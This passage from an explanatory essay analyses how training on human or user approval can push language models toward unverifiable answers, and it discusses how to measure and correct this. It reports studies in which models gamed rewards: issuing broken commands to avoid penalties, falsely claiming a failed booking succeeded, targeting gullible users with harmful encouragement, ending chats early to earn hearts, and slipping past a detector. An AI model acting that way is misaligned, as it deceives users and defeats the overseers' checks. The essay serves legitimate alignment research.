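The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward was more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones users would have rejected.

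The same mechanism affected Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, which the company trains on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases. In the first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. In the second, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Editing rates fell sharply until the developers changed the reward.

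This is a company's own account, and the reward came from users' behaviour rather than raters' preferences, but it is evidence from a deployed product that a model can learn to influence which of its work is judged. It also explains why training can make clarifying questions rarer when raters treat a question as a disappointing answer, or more common when a question earns a neutral score and an attempt risks a negative one.

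### Choosing which side to argue

On questions of opinion, a model that knows something about its judge can choose the side the judge is likely to favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models do this. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeated each question in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They then told each model to convince a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's view, and asked the model which side it would defend.

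The models abandoned their original view much more often when they had a description of the judge, both in debates and when arguing alone. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one.

Choosing the described judge's side did not help the debaters win. The real judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, and the debaters persuaded it more often when they defended their original views. This counts against the drift argument, because training on such verdicts would reward a model for keeping its own position. However, the judge picked the same side of a question about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. The debaters may have won more often with their original views because the judge already favored those sides.

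When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, however, it rated those against the model's original view as clearer and more relevant. Training on ratings of argument quality could therefore reward a model for switching sides even where training on verdicts does not.

The experiment involved no training, and the prompt told the models to win. It shows that models can use a description of the judge to choose a position, but not that approval training taught them to. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment also can't show whether models would give up a true position as readily as an opinion.

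#### Why people often choose the truth

A model rewarded for persuasion might prefer to tell the truth if people who want to persuade others do. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) let 276 students choose between recording a video about a real news event and one about an event they had made up. The researchers varied the payment for each kind of video and whether payment depended on a viewer believing the student.

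| Payment | Chose the true video when a viewer had to believe it | Chose the true video when belief did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for either video | 94% | 90% |
| $10 for a true video, $20 for a false one | 67% | 18% |

When truth and lies paid the same, only 6% of the students who had to persuade someone chose to lie. That share rose to 33% when a lie paid double if believed, but 82% lied when a lie paid double whether or not anyone believed it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people tell the truth partly because they expect it to be more persuasive. On this view, the need to persuade keeps people honest, whereas according to the drift argument, pursuing approval would move a model away from questions where truth matters.

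The 94% figure is weaker support for this view than it looks, because 90% also chose the truth when they had nobody to persuade, which suggests that most people don't lie when they gain nothing by it.

The students' expectations were also largely mistaken. In an earlier experiment with 100 other students, senders expected viewers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. RLHF responds to raters' actual verdicts, so with a reward of 0.56 for truth and 0.52 for falsehood, the reweighting formula at β = 5 would raise the share of true videos from 50% to only 55%.

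Expectations alone also cannot explain the students' honesty. By the earlier senders' estimates, a false video at double pay was worth $10.20 on average and a true one $6.70, yet two-thirds of students chose the true one. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia find that a moderate reluctance to lie, together with an aversion to risk, could account for this. A language model needs a similar restraint, from its base policy or from another reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence against premise 4, that nothing else holds the mix fixed, than against the claim that approval gives a model an incentive to change the mix.

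### One conversation in three turns

Steering a conversation takes more turns than choosing a side. Suppose the model gives the tenant a correct legal answer and ends by asking how the landlord behaved on moving day. The tenant describes a rude phone call and asks whether the landlord had planned to keep the money all along. The model replies that it sounds that way, though neither of them can check the landlord's motives. The tenant then asks for an angry letter, and the model drafts one. Each reply answers the tenant's latest question, but the conversation is no longer about the law.

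Whether training teaches the model to ask about moving day depends on which ratings count toward the first reply. In an invented example, users approve of 66% of replies about the law and 71% of replies about motives or the letter. Adding the question lowers approval of the first reply from 66% to 64%.

| What training rewards | Staying with the law | Steering toward motives |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply's own rating | 0.66 | 0.64 |
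| The sum of all three ratings | 0.66 + 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.98 | 0.64 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 2.06 |

Training makes the question about moving day rarer if it rewards each reply only for its own rating, and more common if it rewards the first reply for the whole conversation. Many systems fall between these extremes and multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for each turn of delay. Steering then increases the total discounted reward when 0.05γ + 0.05γ² exceeds 0.02, or when γ is above about 0.31.

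#### Goodbyes that earned hearts

Rewards for single replies can also redirect a conversation by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users had given to about 0.1% of messages. They weighted the predicted chance of a heart at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

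| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a prompt was unclear. This effect required no planning ahead, because the reward predicted the reaction to a single message. The reward favoured messages typical of the end of a conversation, which gave users fewer openings to continue.

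### Training on users who differ

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model can tell what kind of user it is talking to. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations with the latest version and trained it again. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky behaviour and politics.

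In the booking task, the reservation software failed, but the user could not see that it had. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it reported the error. Through training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to question whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying largely disappeared, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. This moved the conversation from whether the reservation had worked, which the user would eventually find out, to whether the trip was wise, which is harder to settle.

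For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. The character descriptions of the users who rewarded it initially marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't explicitly call them gullible.

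Such a small minority can be enough because the reweighting formula applies to one prompt at a time. The best reply to a user the model can recognise therefore doesn't depend on what most users prefer. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement raises their ratings by 0.6 but lowers everyone else's by 0.3. If the model can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by about 0.28. If it can, encouraging only the susceptible users raises their ratings and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

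Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing in safety data did not reliably help, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can then learn only tactics that work on raters in general, unless the raters write the prompts and reveal something about themselves.

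The study used no human users, and the researchers had designed the simulated feedback to reward bad behaviour. The later trial at Meta used real users and found that the model took a cheerier tone and said goodbye prematurely, but it did not test whether the model treated susceptible users differently. Evidence for steering over more steps is weaker still. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two, apparently because training was unstable.

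### Changing the audience

A system can also improve its results by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) generalises this problem to auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In a news service, the mix of readers may change (covariate shift), or the same readers may come to prefer different articles (concept shift). Either change can make clicks easier to predict even if the prediction method doesn't improve.

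Krueger and colleagues distinguished between having an incentive to cause such a shift and being able to learn to act on that incentive. An incentive is "hidden" if the training method would not teach the behaviour, even with unlimited experience. To test this, they built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. A learner that always defects therefore scores −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

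The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which should have made learners ignore the next round and defect. Ordinary learners did defect, but many cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated earlier were now collecting the benefits, so the selection step tended to keep them. Q-learning, another standard method, mostly cooperated in three of five runs even with a discount factor of zero and no selection step.

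The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and how often readers returned depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership faster and readers' interests more. Since the researchers had built both kinds of shift into the simulation, the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them. In the simpler tests, moving learners between copies of the environment largely removed the incentive, because a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier actions, but this did not work in the news simulation. Williams and colleagues cite later studies of recommender systems that also found incentives to influence users.

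Chatbot developers make a similar selection when they release several versions and keep the one that users rate best or return to most. If users have time to leave or change their habits before the comparison ends, a version can win partly because of the audience it has attracted. Scoring every version on the same prompts removes that advantage. Han and colleagues did this with 10,000 prompts when they predicted how many hearts a new model would receive.

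The audience can also change without any such selection. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask about facts and half want personal support. For each new round of data collection, 60% of the first group and 70% of the second return. With no new users, those seeking support would make up 68% of the audience after five rounds and 82% after ten. If the developer draws each round's prompts from current users, the mix of training questions changes in the same proportion, even if the model never learns to attract anyone. New users would slow or reverse the change, depending on what they asked about.

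### The missing evidence on topics

None of these experiments trained a model on approval and then measured whether its users' questions had moved toward topics where truth has little persuasive advantage. Such a shift remains a conjecture, though there are plausible mechanisms that could cause it.

The Meta trial comes closest to a direct test. Before training, heart reactions clustered in conversations about emotional bonds with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But these increases are in the reaction rate within each use, and Han and colleagues did not report whether the uses became more or less common. The model could have become more appealing in emotional conversations while people brought it the same mix of questions as before.

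The case for premise 2 therefore depends on how a developer collects feedback. With fixed prompts and ratings of single answers, a model can still reinterpret a question, answer a related one or choose a side, but the evidence that approval training teaches it to do so is indirect. A model trained on live users has more ways to influence what it is judged on. In two documented cases, Composer avoided risky edits and the Meta chatbot said goodbye early, which changed what users had a chance to judge. Neither case involved a shift to questions on which false answers are harder to detect.

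## Measuring the drift and correcting for it

None of the training experiments measured both how often a model used each answer form and how well raters told true answers from false ones in that form. They therefore can't show how much of a loss came from drift and how much came from errors becoming more convincing. A fairly simple calculation can separate the two.

### Splitting the change in two

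Researchers start with a fixed set of questions whose answers they know. The base policy and the trained model each answer every question several times. One group of people sorts the answers by form, and another checks them against the known answers. Raters then approve or reject the answers under the same conditions as in training, without knowing which model wrote them.

If w is the share of answers in a form and t is the truth advantage in that form, the average truth advantage is the sum of w · t over all forms. Writing w′ and t′ for the values after training, the change in the average is

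Σ (w′ − w) · t + Σ w′ · (t′ − t)

The first sum is the part due to drift, and the second is the part due to changes within forms. In an invented example, training changes both.

| | Checkable share | Unverifiable share | Checkable truth advantage | Unverifiable truth advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.426 |
| After | 45% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.236 |

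With the new shares and the old advantages, the average would be 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.281. The shift between forms therefore accounts for 0.145 of the 0.190 fall. The drop in the checkable advantage from 0.60 to 0.50 accounts for the other 0.045. If raters became as good at judging checkable answers as they were before training, the average would recover less than a quarter of the loss.

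The order of the two steps affects the split. Changing the advantages first gives 0.070 for changes within forms and 0.120 for drift. Researchers should report the split for both orders, or choose one order before they see the data.

Measuring a share takes far fewer answers than measuring a truth advantage. A few hundred answers from each model are enough to establish that a share has risen from 30% to 55%. If raters approve 90% of true and 30% of false checkable answers before training, and 85% and 35% after it, the truth advantage falls by 0.10. With 200 true and 200 false answers from each model, that fall is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. With 500 of each, it is nearly three standard errors.

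The mix of questions answered in each form can also change. If a model stops giving checkable answers to hard questions, its remaining checkable answers will be to easier questions, which raters may know more about. The truth advantage for checkable answers could then rise even though raters had become no better at judging any given question. Sorting answers by both form and question difficulty avoids mistaking this change for an improvement within the form.

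### Where the measurement can go wrong

#### Who labels the forms

Mistakes by the people or models that label the forms can hide drift. Suppose the labeller in the example initially mislabels 10% of each form. After training, the unverifiable answers sound more precise, and the labeller mistakes 30% of them for checkable ones. The measured unverifiable share then rises only from 34% to 43%. If answers in both forms are equally often true, the calculation attributes just 0.039 of the fall to drift and 0.151 to changes within forms, nearly the reverse of the correct result.

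Labellers therefore need to know what the raters could have checked, because they can't tell this from the wording alone. Researchers should also test the labeller separately on answers from each model. Admissions of ignorance need their own category, because the developer may want the model to shift from wrong guesses to "I don't know".

#### Questions without known answers

Researchers cannot measure the truth advantage on questions whose answers nobody knows. They can approximate such questions by hiding a known fact from raters, as the shopping experiment did, or by collecting ratings of forecasts before the outcome is known. They can still count how often a model makes claims that will never be settled, but they should not assume that the truth advantage is zero for these claims, since raters may prefer false claims that are more reassuring than the truth.

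#### Approval gains that are real

A rise in approval can come from better answers or from a shift toward unverifiable ones, and approval ratings alone can't show which happened. In the earlier worked example, strong optimization raised mean approval from 0.676 to 0.704 by moving the model to 85% unverifiable answers. Raising the model's accuracy from 60% to 67% with the mix unchanged would have produced the same gain. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure accuracy on the same questions, or show some raters the facts and check whether the gain remains.

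### Corrections and what they act on

Some corrections change how often a model uses a form of answer, while others make its answers more accurate within a form.

| Correction | What it changes | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a form of answer | Lowers the score of every answer in that form | Form only |
| Feedback after the outcome | Shows evaluators what followed from the advice | Form and accuracy |
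| Fact-checking rewards | Scores the individual claims in an answer | Mainly accuracy among checkable claims |
| Credit for admitting ignorance | Scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer | Form, by replacing guesses with abstentions |
| Better-equipped raters | Raises the chance of finding an error | Accuracy, and form in a direction that depends on which claims raters can now check |
| Audits of rater state | Looks for ratings that reflect working conditions | Neither directly |

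### A penalty that holds the mix fixed

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They require that the share of answers endorsing a user's false belief be no higher than under the base policy. Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest, by KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Their Theorem 6 shows that training finds this policy if the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every endorsing answer:

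λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of endorsing and correcting answers. The penalty divides the weight of every endorsing answer by m₁/m₀. This makes the two averages equal, which returns the share of endorsing answers to its original level. If training would reduce that share without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

The penalty lowers the reward for every endorsing answer by the same amount, so training still favours better answers over worse ones among both endorsements and corrections. It changes only the proportion of endorsements to corrections. It doesn't make the remaining endorsements less convincing or the corrections more accurate.

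Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It holds the average share of responses endorsing the belief fixed, so endorsement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues' own work on this point is theoretical, and they leave for future work whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

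#### From agreement to verifiability

The same algebra also holds for a penalty on unverifiable answers. In the worked example where the model can't tell which of its answers are true, unverifiable answers lead by 0.052 in mean approval, so a penalty of 0.052 would keep their share at 30% no matter how strong the optimization is.

The developer would need a detector for unverifiable answers. Shapira and colleagues warn that even agreement is hard to detect, because a model can convey it through selective framing. They also warn that a model may learn to exploit a detector's systematic errors during training. Verifiability is even harder to detect, because it depends on the rater as well as the text.

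Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the unverifiable answers because they share an unusual style. Initially, 30% of all answers are unverifiable and the detector flags 24%. If the developer sets the penalty from the detector's labels and trains at β = 50, the flagged share stays at 24%, but the actual share of unverifiable answers rises to about 65% because the model moves to the style the detector misses. Judged by the detector's labels alone, the correction would appear to have worked completely.

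The developer would also have to decide where the penalty applies. The original penalty covers only prompts with a false belief. Some questions have no checkable answer, and penalizing unverifiable answers to them would discourage reasonable forecasts and interpretations. The base policy's share of unverifiable answers may also be a poor target, because if that share is already too high, the penalty does nothing to reduce it.

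### Feedback after the consequences

In the shopping experiment, a customer judged the assistant before learning whether the product had the feature they needed. Liang and colleagues propose delaying that judgment. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A separate simulation then produces the outcome, and the evaluator judges the conversation after seeing that outcome.

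The simulation must not depend on what the assistant told the user. In the product example, an assurance raised the customer's confidence from 50% to 90%, so the customer expected a value of 0.8 from buying. If half of such products have the feature, half of the simulated purchases will be worth 1 and half will be worth −1, whatever the assistant promised. The assurance raises the value the customer expects but not the average result, so training no longer rewards it.

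To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained a second version of Llama-3-8b on simulated hindsight, again using feedback from a language model. In a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios, they compared this version with the one trained on first impressions.

| Measure | Trained on first impressions | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
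| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained one. People's first ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated significantly with how well their decisions turned out, but their first ratings of the other assistant did not.

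Hindsight training can change both the form and the accuracy of answers, because the outcome confirms or refutes claims that the evaluator couldn't otherwise check. In one example, the assistant trained on first impressions claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight correctly said that none did. The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.50 after hindsight training, and 0.43 after training on first impressions.

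Hindsight feedback can bias a model toward caution. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information about the products. An assistant that talked customers out of good purchases would therefore receive few complaints, and training on such feedback could reward unfounded warnings. Showing non-buyers what they missed would reduce this bias.

Simulated outcomes are also only as accurate as the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't encourage an assistant to mislead, because they don't depend on what the assistant says. But if the model giving the advice also simulates the results and wrongly predicts that a drug works, the simulated patients will recover and the evaluator will approve of the bad advice. Real outcomes avoid this problem, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted a misleading chatbot less after learning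 the right answers. However, real outcomes can take months to appear, and neither real nor simulated outcomes can show whether a patient would have recovered without the drug. Liang and colleagues also note that decisions with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

### Rewards for facts that check out

A program can check more facts than a human rater has time for. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, an automated system in which a language model splits an answer into individual claims and compares each with web search results. They made it fast enough for reinforcement learning by cutting the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

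If T is the number of claims in an answer and F is the number that the search results support, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. Here λ is the weight on detail, not the earlier penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rates in the last column come from GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's answers with the original model's.

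| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

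Rewarding precision alone greatly reduced unsupported claims but made the answers less useful. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. It had switched to a related question that it could easily answer correctly. A reward for true facts can therefore also cause the kind of substitution that approval training might.

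The researchers also warn that rewarding precision can make answers shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. In the table, however, the precision reward increased the number of supported claims. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, because of which a single correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

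Fact-checking rewards mainly improve accuracy among checkable claims, and they may push a model toward statements that can't be checked. VeriScore extracts only claims that it classifies as verifiable. An answer with ten such claims, six of them supported, gets a precision score of 6/11, or 0.55, because the formula adds one to the number of claims. If the model replaces the four unsupported claims with statements that VeriScore does not extract, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this happens, but counting the statements that VeriScore leaves out would show whether it does. They also did not have people check the results, and they acknowledge that training may adapt a model to the quirks of one verification system. To limit that risk, they used different models for verification in training and in the final evaluation.

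### Credit for admitting ignorance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer can only gain by guessing. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

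They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure would score −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. With a threshold of 50%, it would score 0.2 on average, so it should answer. Under this kind of scoring, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

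This proposal concerns evaluation, but developers use test scores to choose and tune models. Kalai and colleagues show how accuracy scores can discourage a useful change. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so its accuracy score fell.

Other researchers have put the same idea into the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) compares the scores of several answers to the same question during training. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score −1, training favors neither. Scoring the abstention 0 makes training favor it over the wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,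 particularly in larger models.

This correction replaces guesses with admissions of ignorance. If the reward for abstaining is too high, the model will also stop answering questions it could probably get right.

#### When the grader can't check the answer

The scoring rule assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. Suppose instead that the grader catches only a share c of the wrong answers and gives the others full credit. The expected score for answering is then

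1 − (1 − p) · c / (1 − t)

Abstaining scores better than guessing only if c, the share of errors the grader catches, is greater than (1 − t)/(1 − p), where t is the confidence threshold and p is the model's confidence. If the model is 60% sure and the threshold is 75%, the grader has to catch more than 62.5% of errors. If the grader caught only 5% of the errors in unverifiable answers, those answers would score 0.92 on average, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance and −0.6 for guessing when every error is caught.

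With no penalty for errors, the unverifiable answer would average 0.98 and the fully checkable guess 0.60, a lead of 0.38. With the penalty, the unverifiable answer's lead over the next best option, abstaining, grows to 0.92. Raters who penalize wrong answers heavily but can't check every form of answer could therefore increase the incentive to drift. The rule is safer when training uses questions with known answers, although the model may not learn from them to abstain on questions without known answers.

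A model can also get around the rule by giving vague answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts an open-ended answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, so an answer that says almost nothing could count as correct. The paper acknowledges that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete, and that models can also show uncertainty by hedging, omitting details or asking questions. A grader would have to give full credit only to specific answers.

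### Raters' tools and working conditions

Raters are more likely to find an error when they have more time, relevant expertise or access to sources. Verified quotations had this effect in the debate experiments, and a second advisor helped judges with strong prior beliefs. Such help can let raters check claims they otherwise couldn't, but it can backfire if it covers only claims they could already check.

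In the first invented example, a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 68% of its checkable answers and about 76% of its unverifiable ones. Suppose a new tool helps raters catch more errors in checkable answers, so that they approve only 20% of the false ones instead of 50%. Approval of checkable answers falls to 56%, and the lead of unverifiable answers grows from about 8 points to 20. If the model can't recognise its own errors, the tool therefore strengthens the training pressure toward unverifiable answers. Developers should direct new tools at the claims raters currently can't check, or have raters mark down claims without support.

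Even well-equipped raters may judge differently under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressing work could make raters favour answers that offer immediate validation, especially to users in distress. If a fraction f of ratings comes from affected raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing it rises by f · δ. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and checks of agreement between raters could miss it because raters may shift together.

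Even a small shift could matter. In their illustrative example, a fifth of ratings are affected and δ is 15 points, so an otherwise evenly matched answer wins 53% of its comparisons. That is a lead of about 0.12 on the reward model's log-odds scale. Training at β = 5 would then raise the share of such answers from 30% to about 44%.

Working conditions also make ratings less independent. If a company employs 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.1 is an assumption.

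An audit would look for changes in ratings during a shift, after exposure to disturbing material, or after a change in company policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would consider the hypothesis weakened if ratings stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version, and instructions. Testing some of their predictions requires records that only developers have. A developer could extend the audit to measure drift by giving raters the same pairs of checkable and unverifiable answers early and late in a shift.

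A developer could act on an audit by discarding ratings made after exposure to distressing material, but this could remove many of the ratings on sensitive prompts, which would change the mix of questions in the training data. Collecting new ratings of the same prompts from rested raters would avoid that.
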